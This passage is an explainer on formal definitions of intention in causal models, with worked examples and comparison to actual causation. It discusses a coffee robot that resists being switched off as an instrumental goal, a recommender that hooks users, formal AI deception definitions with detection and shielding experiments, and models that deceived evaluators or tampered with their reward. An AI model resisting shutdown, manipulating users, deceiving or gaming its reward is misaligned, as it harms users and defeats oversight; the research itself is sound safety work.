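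With both alternatives in the reference set, Daniel intends the schools but not the clinics. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is better than 8, so the schools pass the test alone. If the 4 clinics were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so the clinics fail alone. They can't pass together with the schools either, because a set that contains the schools and anything else isn't minimal. With only "do nothing" in the reference set, doing nothing would be worth 5 if the schools were guaranteed, 4 if the clinics were and 9 if both were. Only 9 is better than 8, so the pair is minimal and Daniel intends both.

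However, comparing an action only with doing nothing can miss some of what the agent intends. In another of their examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, and the effort of saving anyone takes 1 off the total. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which he values at 10.5. Saving George is therefore worth 9, saving Tom and Jim 8.5, and doing nothing 0, so he saves George. He seems to do so partly for the sake of his shoes, but the comparison with doing nothing doesn't show this, because doing nothing wouldn't ruin them either. If we add saving Tom and Jim to the reference set, guaranteeing that the shoes survive makes that alternative worth 19, more than saving George. Under the definition, he then intends to save his shoes as well as George.

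The last of these examples concerns two jobs. Either would earn the agent $1,000, worth 5 to him, at a cost of 1 in effort. One job would also impress his girlfriend, worth 3, and the other would please his parents, worth 2. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7. What he intends by taking it depends on the comparison:

| Action taken | Reference set | What the agent intends |
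|---|---|---|
| Daniel chooses programme 1 | Do nothing | Schools and clinics |
| Daniel chooses programme 1 | Do nothing; programme 2 | Schools |
| Agent saves George | Do nothing | George's life |
| Agent saves George | Do nothing; save Tom and Jim | George's life and his own shoes |
| Agent takes the job that impresses his girlfriend | No job | The money and impressing her |
| Agent takes the job that impresses his girlfriend | The other job | Impressing her |

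Adding an alternative can only make clause (a) easier to satisfy. A variable that failed the clause on its own may now satisfy it, which adds an intention, as with the shoes. But a variable that satisfied the clause only together with another may now satisfy it alone, and the other is then no longer intended, as with Daniel's clinics.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend small reference sets partly because an agent may have too many possible actions to check them all, and partly because there is often a natural default. But when the agent has chosen the default, the set must include another action. For example, to ask what someone intends by standing still while a child drowns, we have to compare standing still with something else. They suggest that the set might also include the action society regards as moral, the cheapest action, or the one that is best for everyone.

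Each row of the table answers a different question, as with Bob's choice of fire over flooding. The man with two job offers took a job rather than no job for the money and to impress his girlfriend, and he took this job rather than the other one to impress her. Both answers are correct, and we could run the test against each alternative separately and collect the results. Daniel would then intend both the schools and the clinics, and George's rescuer would still have both of his intentions. The problem arises when clause (a) pools several alternatives and the most favourable one determines the result.

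Adding the moral choice to the set raises a different problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want a definition of intention that can be used as one part of judging moral responsibility. If we need to know what the agent ought to have done before we can tell that he meant to save his shoes, our judgment of his intention already includes some of the moral judgment it was supposed to inform. They accept that people may disagree about the right model, and that the agent's intentions will differ depending on the model.

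### One reason can hide another

Louis valued the two deaths equally, but the definition works less well when an agent's reasons differ in strength. Suppose that Rufus's death is worth 70 to Louis and Sibella's is worth 30, and that the effort and expense of planting the bomb reduce his utility by 40. Planting it is then worth 70 + 30 − 40 = 60. The numbers in this part do not come from a published source.

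If Rufus were going to die anyway, leaving the bomb at home would be worth 70, so his death passes the test on its own. If Sibella were going to die anyway, leaving it at home would be worth only 30, so her death alone fails. The two deaths together pass, but they are not a minimal set, because Rufus's death passes without Sibella's. Louis therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, although he wants her dead and his bomb will kill her.

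The verdict on Sibella changes with the cost of the bomb:

| Cost of bombing | Value of bombing | Rufus's death guaranteed (worth 70) | Sibella's death guaranteed (worth 30) | Deaths that Louis intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | Fails | Fails | Both, as a pair |
| 40 | 60 | Passes | Fails | Rufus's only |
| 80 | 20 | Passes | Passes | Both, each on its own |

Sibella's death is intended if the cost is below 30, unintended from 30 up to 70, and intended again from 70 up to 100, where the bomb stops being worth planting. Below 30, Louis would have planted the bomb for her death alone. From 70 upwards, he would not have planted it without her death. In between, her death alone would not have been enough reason to plant the bomb, and he would have planted it without her death. Removing outcomes instead of guaranteeing them gives the same results in all three rows, since each death is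 worth the same to Louis whether or not he plants the bomb.

One could defend the middle row by comparing it to the case of Duff's teacher. He rather hoped that the failing grade would hurt Pat, but he would have given it anyway, and we agreed that he did not intend to hurt her. Perhaps Sibella's death is also just a bonus. On this view, whether a desire counts as a reason for an action depends on what it has to outweigh, so we should expect the price of the bomb to make a difference.

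That defence is less convincing when the hidden reason is a good one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a trolley case in which the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. They conclude that an agent who pulls the lever intends both to kill him and to save the five on the main track. If each life saved is worth 1 and the man's death is worth −1, pulling the lever is worth 5 + 10 − 1 = 14. Not pulling is worth 9 if only the man's death is guaranteed, and 5 if only the rescue of the five is guaranteed. Both values are below 14, so, as they say, both outcomes are needed to make not pulling as good as pulling.

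Suppose that pulling the lever will also injure the agent, with a disutility of 6, so that pulling is worth 8. The man's death now passes the test on its own, because 9 is more than 8, while the rescue of the five still fails, because 5 is less than 8. The agent therefore intends to kill the man but does not intend to save the five. In the same paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of praiseworthiness that is zero for any outcome the agent did not intend. They also think that an action deserves more praise the more the agent sacrifices, but under their definition this agent loses all praise for saving the five because he was willing to be injured.

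Ashton suggests a way of modelling such cases that would help with Louis, though not with the trolley agent. He considers a plane owner with two insurance policies, either of which would make the bomb worthwhile. Testing one payout at a time implies that the owner intends to collect on neither. One solution is to test sets of outcomes, as the 2018 definition does. Another is to merge events that have the same causes and are both good or both bad for the agent. The two deaths in Louis's case would then become a single variable worth 100, which passes at every cost up to 100. But the merged variable would also pass if Sibella's death were worth only 1 to him, so we could no longer distinguish a reason from a trivial bonus.

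### Reasons in a chain

A second kind of hidden reason arises when one wanted outcome causes another. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student decides whether to study for an exam. Studying leads to good grades, which lead to a job. She values studying itself at -1, the grades at 10, and the job at another 10. The total is 19, and either benefit alone would have been enough to make her study. Intuitively, she intends to get both the grades and the job.

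If the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, so the job alone fails the test. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow from them, and not studying would be worth 20. The grades alone therefore pass the test, so the pair of grades and job is not minimal. The definition implies that she does not intend to get the job.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that the model is too coarse. They add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If this feeling and the job are both guaranteed, she has no reason to study. Guaranteeing only one of them leaves her a reason, so the two together form a minimal set. Guaranteeing the grades alone still removes her reason to study. In the revised model, she therefore intends to get the grades, the feeling and the job.

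But adding the variable solves the problem only if the 10 that she assigned to the grades is assigned to the sense of accomplishment instead. If she values the grades for their own sake and the feeling is worth nothing to her, then guaranteeing the feeling and the job gives her only 10, and the definition still counts the job as unintended. So the reply helps only with a student who wants good grades for the satisfaction they bring.

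How much she dislikes studying also matters. If that dislike took 12 off the value of studying, studying would be worth 8 overall, and a guaranteed job worth 10 would be enough to stop her. Therefore, if two students wanted the job equally, one who hates studying would intend to get the job, while one who hardly minds studying would not.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention, like causation and blameworthiness, depends on the choice of variables. They also rely on this choice in the loop version of the trolley problem, where the verdict depends on whether the model separates hitting a man from killing him. This is reasonable if we read the model as the agent's own view of the situation, because people differ in the distinctions they draw. But it also means that two observers who agree on everything the agent did, believed and preferred can still disagree about what she intended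 if they describe her preferences using different variables.

The guarantees also require utilities for worlds that the model's equations rule out, such as one where the student has the job without the grades. Ashton asks whether the plane owner should count the insurance money as a gain in a world where the insurer has paid but the plane never exploded, and whether, if so, the utility function implicitly encodes causal information. The verdict depends on whether the money counts as a gain. If it is worth nothing to the owner in that world, guaranteeing the payout gives him no reason to leave the bomb at home, so the payout on its own fails the test. Ashton thinks influence diagrams handle utility more naturally, because their separate utility nodes allow the money to have its own value however it arrives.

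### How hard is the definition to apply?

A computer can efficiently check whether an agent intended an action by calculating the expected utility of each available action. The time this takes grows polynomially with the number of actions and the number of model-setting pairs the agent considers possible.

Checking an intended outcome takes much more work. We have to find a set that passes the guarantee test and show that every smaller set inside it fails. With 20 variables, there are 2²⁰ sets, slightly more than a million. We can't assume that a set passes whenever part of it does, because the extra variables may be bad for the agent. Guaranteeing Rufus's death might keep Louis at home, but guaranteeing a jail sentence as well might not.

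Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most computer scientists believe is harder than the better-known class NP. Deciding whether an event is part of an actual cause has the same logical form and is known to be that hard. They expect the problem to be manageable in practice because usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent. If no minimal set has more than k members, the time needed grows only as a polynomial of degree k. With 20 variables and sets of at most three, there are 1,350 sets to consider.

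### Several agents

The 2018 model has a single action variable, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say it could handle several agents and sequences of actions. Hammond and colleagues make this extension in *structural causal games*, which are structural causal models with the decisions and utilities of more than one agent. They keep the minimal set, the positive probability and the best value, but compute every expectation assuming that all the agents follow a given set of policies. So when we ask what one agent would do under a guarantee, the others keep their policies.

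Hammond and colleagues give an example in which one robot can move quickly, at some risk of breaking an item, and another robot patrols if it sees the first one moving quickly. Patrolling obstructs the fast robot and reduces its payoff to zero. They find that the patrolling robot does not intend to reduce the other robot's payoff. If its own payoff were guaranteed, it would have no incentive to patrol, so its own payoff is a minimal set that does not include the other robot's payoff.

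Payoffs are variables in these games, so an agent can intend to affect its own, as almost any agent that acts for a reason does. If an agent is guaranteed the payoffs its action would have earned, every alternative is as good as the action, so the full set of its payoffs always passes clause (a). To learn about the agent's means, we have to look for minimal sets among the other variables. The verdict on the patrolling robot therefore requires that no minimal set include the other robot's payoff. Finding one that leaves it out is not enough, because another might include it.

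## How do Ward and colleagues revise the definition?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify the variables an agent acts to affect, and then pick out the best value each might take. Ward and colleagues keep the first step almost unchanged but replace the second. They guarantee an outcome in only some settings, and look for the smallest set of settings for which this guarantee removes the agent's reason for acting.

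### From outcomes to settings

Ward and colleagues reach their formal definition through three informal versions. The first is the simple guarantee test, which we applied to Bob's garage. The second allows for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would make her give. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If we guarantee one benefit whether or not she gives, keeping the money is worth 4, so she still gives. If we guarantee two, keeping the money is worth 8, so she keeps it. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set of guarantees that changes her choice, and Alice intends all three. She does not intend the newsletter, because it belongs to no minimal set.

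The third version adds settings. A spy in an enemy navy wants its submarines to sail into a minefield, which lies either to their east or to their west. He knows where it is and signals accordingly, intending the submarines to go east when the minefield is to the east and west when it is to the west. If his signal fails to arrive, the submarines choose a direction at random. If they happen to choose the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted, but he did not intentionally cause it, because they would have gone the same way whatever he had signalled.

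The 2018 definition can lose this link between outcome and setting. Suppose the minefield is to the east 60% of the time, every signal arrives, and a hit is worth 1 to the spy. Clause (c) compares sending the submarines east in every setting, which is worth 0.6, with sending them west in every setting, which is worth 0.4. So the spy intends them to go east and never intends them to go west, even when he sends them west into a minefield. The definition can avoid this result only for facts that an agent learns before acting. If we apply it after the spy has learned where the minefield is, sending the submarines west is worth more whenever the minefield is to the west.

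### The formal definition

An ordinary intervention overrides a variable's equation in every setting, while a *contextual intervention* overrides it only in chosen settings. For example, we can guarantee Bob's insurance payment only in the settings where the insurer is willing to accept a claim.

Write π for the agent's policy and π′ for an alternative. EU(π′, Y ← π in W) is the expected utility of following π′ while the variables in Y keep the values that π would have given them, but only in the settings listed in W. Under the definition, the agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables in O, in a setting e, if three conditions hold:

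1. Some set of variables Y contains O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings, listed in W. The setting e is in the set for every variable in O.
2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, Y ← π in W) for some π′ in the reference set.
3. The inequality fails for every smaller choice of variables and settings within Y and W.

"Intentionally causes" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. It refers to the intention with which the agent acts, and it applies only to outcomes that occur in the given setting.

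All the expectations use the agent's own beliefs, so the agent needs something we can treat as a model of its situation. Ashton and Franklin argue that systems trained without such a model can have intentions, but they admit that they may be stretching the notion of belief.

Bob's case shows how the conditions work together. Always lighting the fire was worth 45 to him, and never lighting it was worth 0. The table shows how much each guarantee would add to the value of never lighting the fire if we applied it in only one setting.

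| Setting | Probability | Payment guaranteed | Loss of garage guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer accepts, car away | 0.45 | 45 | 27 |
| Insurer accepts, car there | 0.45 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Insurer refuses, car away | 0.05 | 0 | −2 |
| Insurer refuses, car there | 0.05 | 0 | −2.5 |

Guaranteeing the payment in either of the first two settings is enough to reach 45. Each setting is a minimal set on its own, so Bob intentionally causes the payment in both.

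For the garage, we need the first two settings together, which add 49.5. The last two only subtract from the total, so they can't belong to a minimal set. The definition therefore implies that if the insurer refuses the claim, Bob did not intentionally cause the loss of his garage. That seems wrong, because he burned it down to get the money, and a later refusal can't change why he lit the fire. The 2018 definition gives the right answer because it doesn't divide the loss of the garage by setting.

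We can repair this by asking two questions. The first is whether Bob *intended* the loss of his garage, which he did if he intentionally causes it in at least one setting that he thinks possible. The second is whether he intentionally caused it on a particular occasion. This also helps with failed attempts. If a surgeon operates and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intentionally cause the patient's survival but still intended it. Ward and colleagues claim that their definition meets Ashton's requirement that intent should not depend on success, because it relies on the agent's model and not on what really happens. Without the repair, however, its verdicts still vary with the setting.

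The order of the conditions matters too. The second condition picks an alternative policy, and the proofs keep that alternative fixed when they test smaller sets. If we read the definition this way, it compares the agent's policy with one alternative at a time. This solves the problem of Daniel the philanthropist, whose intention to support clinics disappeared when the reference set contained both "do nothing" and programme 2. When the alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics, and adding programme 2 to the set cannot change that.

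### The coffee robot

Ashton also requires an agent who intends an end to intend the necessary means. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before it finishes.

Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and each of the three steps subtracts 1, so the full plan is worth 7. A policy that skips the beans produces no coffee and is worth −2. If the robot were going to have beans anyway, that policy would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, more than the full plan. The robot therefore intends to get the beans. The same calculation applies to operating the machine and to staying switched on.

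We get the same result if the only alternative is to do nothing. Guaranteeing the coffee makes doing nothing worth 10, so the coffee is a minimal set. Guaranteeing all three steps also produces the coffee, but guaranteeing only one or two of them does not. The three steps therefore form a second minimal set, and the robot intends each of them. It resists being switched off even though its utility function gives no weight to staying on. In AI safety, a goal that an agent pursues only as a means to another is called an *instrumental goal*.

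### The recommender system

The paper's main example is an algorithm that recommends videos. The user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the algorithm can infer which from past behaviour. The algorithm can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference, and the algorithm gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

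Two policies are optimal, each worth 1. The helpful policy shows whatever the user prefers, and the addictive policy always shows addictive content. Suppose the algorithm follows the addictive policy. Ward and colleagues conclude that it intends the user to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if the user were going to watch regardless.

Whether the algorithm intentionally causes a user to watch depends on the alternative policy. Always showing comedy is worth 0.5, which rises to 1 if we guarantee that drama lovers watch. Guaranteeing that comedy lovers watch adds nothing, because they already do. Compared with this policy, the algorithm causes drama lovers' watching intentionally, but not comedy lovers'. The reverse is true if the alternative is always showing drama. If both alternatives are in the reference set, the definition counts watching by both kinds of user as intentionally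 caused.

When the alternative is the helpful policy, the algorithm intends nothing, because the helpful policy is already worth 1 without any guarantee. Watch time explains why the algorithm showed addictive content instead of only comedy, but not why it showed addictive content instead of what the user liked.

This matters for deciding whether the algorithm is manipulating the user. We can add a variable to the model for whether the user is hooked. Suppose addictive content hooks the user, and a hooked user watches anything. If we guarantee that drama lovers are hooked, always showing comedy becomes worth 1. So the algorithm intends to hook the user when we compare its policy with always showing comedy, but not when we compare it with the helpful policy. A designer who asks whether a recommender intends to manipulate people therefore has to specify which alternative policy to compare it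 with.

Ward and colleagues then suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm a high reward. Say this happens on one evening in five, after the algorithm has chosen the content, and that the reward is 3 for a night of running and 1 for ordinary watching. The addictive policy then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, while always showing comedy has an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. Guaranteeing that drama lovers watch on the evenings when they stay awake would add the missing 0.4 to the comedy policy. Guaranteeing that the app runs all night when the user falls asleep would add nothing, because it would do so under either policy. So the algorithm does not intentionally cause the app to run all night. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that an agent's decision is, in the agent's own model, an actual cause of everything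 the agent intentionally causes.

### Do the two objections to the 2018 definition hold?

Ward and colleagues use the sleeping user to make two objections to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Clause (c) selects the best value, and the best result for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep, so the clause implies that the algorithm intends a result it cannot influence. The clause therefore also implies that the algorithm does not intend the user to watch while awake, although that was why it chose its policy.

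Both objections depend on how we model watch time:

| Model of watch time | What the algorithm intends, by the 2018 definition | Do the objections hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One variable with three values: not watched, watched awake, ran all night | Ran all night | Both hold |
| One variable with two values: watched or not | Watched | Neither holds |
| Two yes-or-no variables: watched awake, ran all night | Watched awake | Neither holds |
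| One variable with three values, and the algorithm knows in advance whether the user will fall asleep | Watched awake, if the user will stay awake; otherwise nothing | Neither holds |

In the second row, the definition does not distinguish between the two kinds of watching, but it does not favor the wrong one. The paper uses this row's variable when it first sets out the example. In the third row, the algorithm has no influence on the variable for running all night. Guaranteeing that variable changes nothing, so it never belongs to a minimal set.

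The objections therefore succeed only if a single variable combines results that the agent can influence with a better one that it cannot, and the agent doesn't know which it will get. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, and could tell the modeller to use two variables instead. As an exception, the second objection also applies when the agent can influence every result, as with the operation that offers a 5% chance of a cure and a 60% chance of ten good years. Separate variables for these two results would again allow the doctor to intend the ten years. The revised definition has the advantage that it can separate the results itself, so the modeller doesn't have to foresee which ones need their own variables.

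The two approaches still overlap considerably. Ward and colleagues show that if an agent intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense, it intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes in some setting.

### What a diagram can tell us

We can sometimes rule out an intention without knowing any utilities or probabilities. We draw an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation depends on it. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of O only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through O to the agent's utility.

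The proof covers two cases. If no path leads from the decision to O, then O has the same value under both policies in every setting, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path leads from O to the utility, guaranteeing O may change its value but does not affect the agent's utility. In either case we can drop O from any set that passes the inequality, so it cannot belong to a minimal set. This shows that the criterion is *sound*. The proof assumes that each variable has its own independent background variable.

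The criterion is also *complete*, which means that no stricter rule based on the diagram alone would be correct. For any diagram with such a path, we can choose equations under which the agent intends an outcome of O. For example, we can give every variable on the path a high and a low value, let each variable copy the one before it, and make the utility depend on nothing else. An agent that chooses the high value then intends every high value along the path.

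A path in the diagram shows only that an intention is possible. If Bob did not care about Alice's car, no path would lead from the car to his utility, and the diagram alone would show that he did not intend to destroy it. In our model he minds a little if it is destroyed, so there is a path, and we have to use the numbers to show that he did not intend to destroy it.

Earlier work on incentives uses the same criterion. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive*. Suppose an agent could choose how its decision affects a variable X without changing the decision's other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some such choice would change the agent's expected utility. In symbols, E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U] for some d.

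Everitt and colleagues also use a recommender system as an example. The posts it recommends influence the user's opinions, which influence how often the user clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change the user's opinions, for instance because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the path through the user's opinions, but the system still has an incentive to recommend posts that the original user would like. If the prediction includes the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the incentive to change those opinions returns.

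Although the two notions share a criterion, either can apply without the other. When Alice's car is beside the garage, Bob would gain 10 if the fire spared it. Controlling what happens to the car would make a difference to him, so there is an instrumental control incentive on it, even though he does not intend to destroy it. The incentive covers anything an agent would benefit or suffer from controlling, whereas intention covers only the agent's reasons for its policy.

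Conversely, an agent can intend an outcome without having an instrumental control incentive on it, as the recommender that hooks its users shows. Compared with always showing comedy, the addictive policy involves an intention to hook the user. But the helpful policy is also optimal, and under that policy the user watches whether or not they are hooked. An instrumental control incentive has to be present under every optimal policy, so there is none on hooking the user. A designer who checked only for such incentives could therefore miss a system that had learned to manipulate people when it could have done just as well by helping them.

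### Reasons that still go missing

The revised definition uses the same inequality and minimality condition as the 2018 one, so it has some of the same problems. It still implies that the student who studies for good grades and a job does not intend to get the job. Her case contains no uncertainty, so limiting the guarantee to particular settings makes no difference.

Minimality over settings adds a new version of the problem. Each night a guard decides whether to lock a warehouse without knowing what is inside. Nine times out of ten it holds paintings, worth 10 to her, and otherwise furniture, worth 6. A thief comes every night and takes whatever is inside if the door is unlocked. The effort of locking up subtracts 5, so locking up is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 5 = 4.6 to her on average.

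If the paintings are guaranteed to be safe, leaving the door unlocked is worth 9, which is more than 4.6. If only the furniture is guaranteed to be safe, leaving the door unlocked is worth just 0.6. The only minimal set therefore consists of the setting with the paintings. On a night when the warehouse holds furniture, the guard does not intentionally cause the furniture to be safe, even though she wants it safe and would have locked the door for the furniture alone.

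Adding an irrelevant fact to the model can reverse this result. Suppose we add a street lamp that is lit half the time and affects nothing. There are now two settings with paintings, each contributing 4.5, and two with furniture, each contributing 0.3. One setting with paintings no longer reaches 4.6, but one with paintings and one with furniture add up to 4.8. Each setting with furniture now belongs to a minimal set, so the guard counts as intentionally keeping the furniture safe, even though her reasons for locking the door should not depend on whether the model includes a lamp.

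The 2018 definition avoids this if we use one variable for whether the contents are safe, since the guard then intends them to be safe. The repair suggested for Bob also avoids it, because the guard intentionally causes the contents to be safe in at least one setting. But if we use separate variables for the paintings and the furniture, the 2018 definition does not count the furniture's safety as intended, with or without the lamp, because the paintings alone are enough to make her lock the door. The repaired definition gives the same result without the lamp, but with the lamp it counts the furniture's safety as intended, because one setting with paintings and one with furniture again form a minimal set.

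### Intention in definitions of deception

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists the 2024 definition among recent proposals and reports that researchers have still not agreed on a formal definition of intention. Ward and three co-authors nevertheless used the guarantee test to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund turned that definition into an automatic check in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023).

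On this definition, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision, the proposition is false, and the target believes it but the signaller does not. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Sahbane and colleagues give the example of a signaller who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and the target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Its best policy is to always defend, so the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

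Always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The honest policy, retreating when weak, is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target were never going to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3, so the signaller intends to prevent an attack. Under the 2024 definition, it intentionally prevents one only when it is weak, which is also when the target is deceived. The last condition for deception also holds, because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, and so its behaviour reveals no belief about its own strength.

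The conditions require an intention to cause the target's decision, but not an intention to cause the false belief. Suppose I want you to arrive on time, so I tell you truthfully that the road is closed, and you take the train. You wrongly believe that the train is cheaper than driving, and you would not have taken it if you had known that it cost more. I know that it costs more, but I have never said anything about the price. All three conditions hold, so the definition implies that I deceived you about the price, which seems incorrect. We could avoid this by also requiring the signaller to intend the false belief, but we would then need a variable for that belief in the model.

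Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing deception during training. The first removes the influence of the signaller's decision on the target's decision, so the signaller can't intend the target's decision under the graphical criterion. The second, called *shielding*, checks each new policy for deception in every setting and keeps an honest policy if the new one fails. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the game above. In a second game, the signaller could gain only by influencing the target's bet on a number. Removing that influence left the signaller with nothing to learn, but shielding again found the best honest policy. Both games are very small, and checking every setting may be impractical in larger ones. Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from.

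Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use the 2023 definition to decide which research falls under a proposed system of safeguards. The system has four levels, based on how much harm a deceptive mechanism could do, regardless of what the researchers want to achieve. But Starace and colleagues assess the intention to deceive "at the design level", meaning that an outcome counts as intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture.

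The design-level test considers the designers' reasons for building a system instead of the system's reasons for its policy, and the two can differ. Starace and colleagues themselves stress that some language models have deceived evaluators although nobody designed them to. They place one study at the highest level of risk because a model learned to tamper with its own reward after training on milder misbehaviour. If nobody built the model to do this, the design-level test finds no intention, and the study would fall outside the safeguards altogether. A guarantee test on the model's own policy could still find an intention.

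## How does intending an outcome relate to causing it?

Ward and colleagues define *intentionally causing* an outcome by three conditions, none of which mentions causation, although the term suggests both an intention and a cause. To see whether agents cause the outcomes they intentionally cause in this sense, we need a separate definition of causing.

The law often uses the *but-for test*, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the test's main weakness with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. Her throw therefore fails the test, although it clearly caused the bottle to shatter.

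### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual cause* in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this later version. It applies to a causal model in one particular setting. The candidate cause, X = x, can be a single event or several events together. It is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

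- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** For some set W of other variables and some other value x′, the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant events from the cause. If someone started a fire by dropping a cigarette and also sneezed, the sneeze is not part of the cause. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause.

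To apply the definition to the bottle, we need variables for who throws and for whose rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit first. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| Intervention | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suzy does not throw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy does not throw, and Billy's rock still misses | No | No | No |
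| Billy does not throw | Yes | No | Yes |

The third row satisfies AC2. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we may hold that fixed, and the bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw. Billy's throw fails AC2 because Suzy's rock did hit, so the bottle shatters without his throw whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

The two earlier versions also allowed us to give variables values that they did not actually have. Halpern illustrates the problem with a story about an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee, and the victim survives. Under the earlier versions, the antidote caused the survival because it would have made a difference if the coffee had been poisoned. The later version does not let us suppose that the coffee was poisoned, so the antidote is only *part of a cause*, together with the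 assassin's change of heart, since we would have to change both for the victim to die.

Researchers have not settled on this definition. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) argues that none of the definitions it reviews should count as *the* definition of actual causality, and notes that some authors prefer to accept several. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove a definition right, and instead tries to show that his is useful. The dispute has little effect on the 2018 definition of intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that another counterfactual definition of causation could replace this one without affecting their other definitions.

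### The same counterfactual, used for two purposes

In both AC2 and the guarantee test, we imagine a different action while holding some variables at the values they had under the original action. The two differ in which variables we hold fixed and in what we then look for.

| | Actual cause | Intended outcome, by the 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|
| What we change | The action, or another candidate cause | The action |
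| What we hold fixed | Other variables, but not the outcome | The outcome, perhaps with other variables |
| What we look for | Does the outcome disappear? | Does the alternative become at least as good? |
| What has to be minimal | The set of events we change | The set of outcomes we hold fixed |
| Which settings count | The actual one | All those the agent thinks possible, weighted by probability |
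| Whose utilities count | Nobody's | The agent's |

We test whether an agent caused an outcome by checking whether it would still occur if the agent acted differently. To test for intention, we suppose that the outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does, and check whether the agent would still have its reason for choosing the policy.

Minimality has a similar effect in the definitions of intention and causation. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. The forest still burns if we remove only one, so the two together are a cause and each is part of it. If the forest would have burned only with both, each is a cause on its own. Similarly, when either death was reason enough for Louis to plant the bomb, we had to guarantee both to stop him, but when he needed both, guaranteeing one was enough.

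The last two rows of the table show that causation depends on what happened, while intention depends on what the agent expected and wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call causation *retrospective* and intending an outcome *prospective*. When Bob strikes the match, we can work out that he intends to collect the insurance, but we can't know whether his fire caused a payment until the insurer decides. Their condition for intending an action is partly retrospective, because it requires that the agent performed the action.

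### Do agents cause what they intentionally cause?

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. An agent can also cause an outcome without intending it. For example, when Alice's car is beside the garage, Bob's fire causes its loss, but he does not intend the loss. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent causes anything in reality, since the agent's model may be wrong.

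Suppose the agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, so that this setting belongs to a minimal set. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome there, guaranteeing the outcome in that setting would change nothing. We could then leave the setting out, so the set would not be minimal. Therefore, the alternative policy would have led to a different outcome in that setting.

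This argument uses AC2 with nothing held fixed, so it shows that the outcome passes the plain but-for test, which is a stronger result than the theorem. The difference matters whenever something else would have brought about the outcome anyway.

### Frankfurt's case

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised the best-known case of this kind. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Black waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink, and if Jones does not, Black will persuade him to shoot Smith instead. Jones is unsure what Black wants or could persuade him to do. Jones poisons the drink, Smith dies, and Black never has to act.

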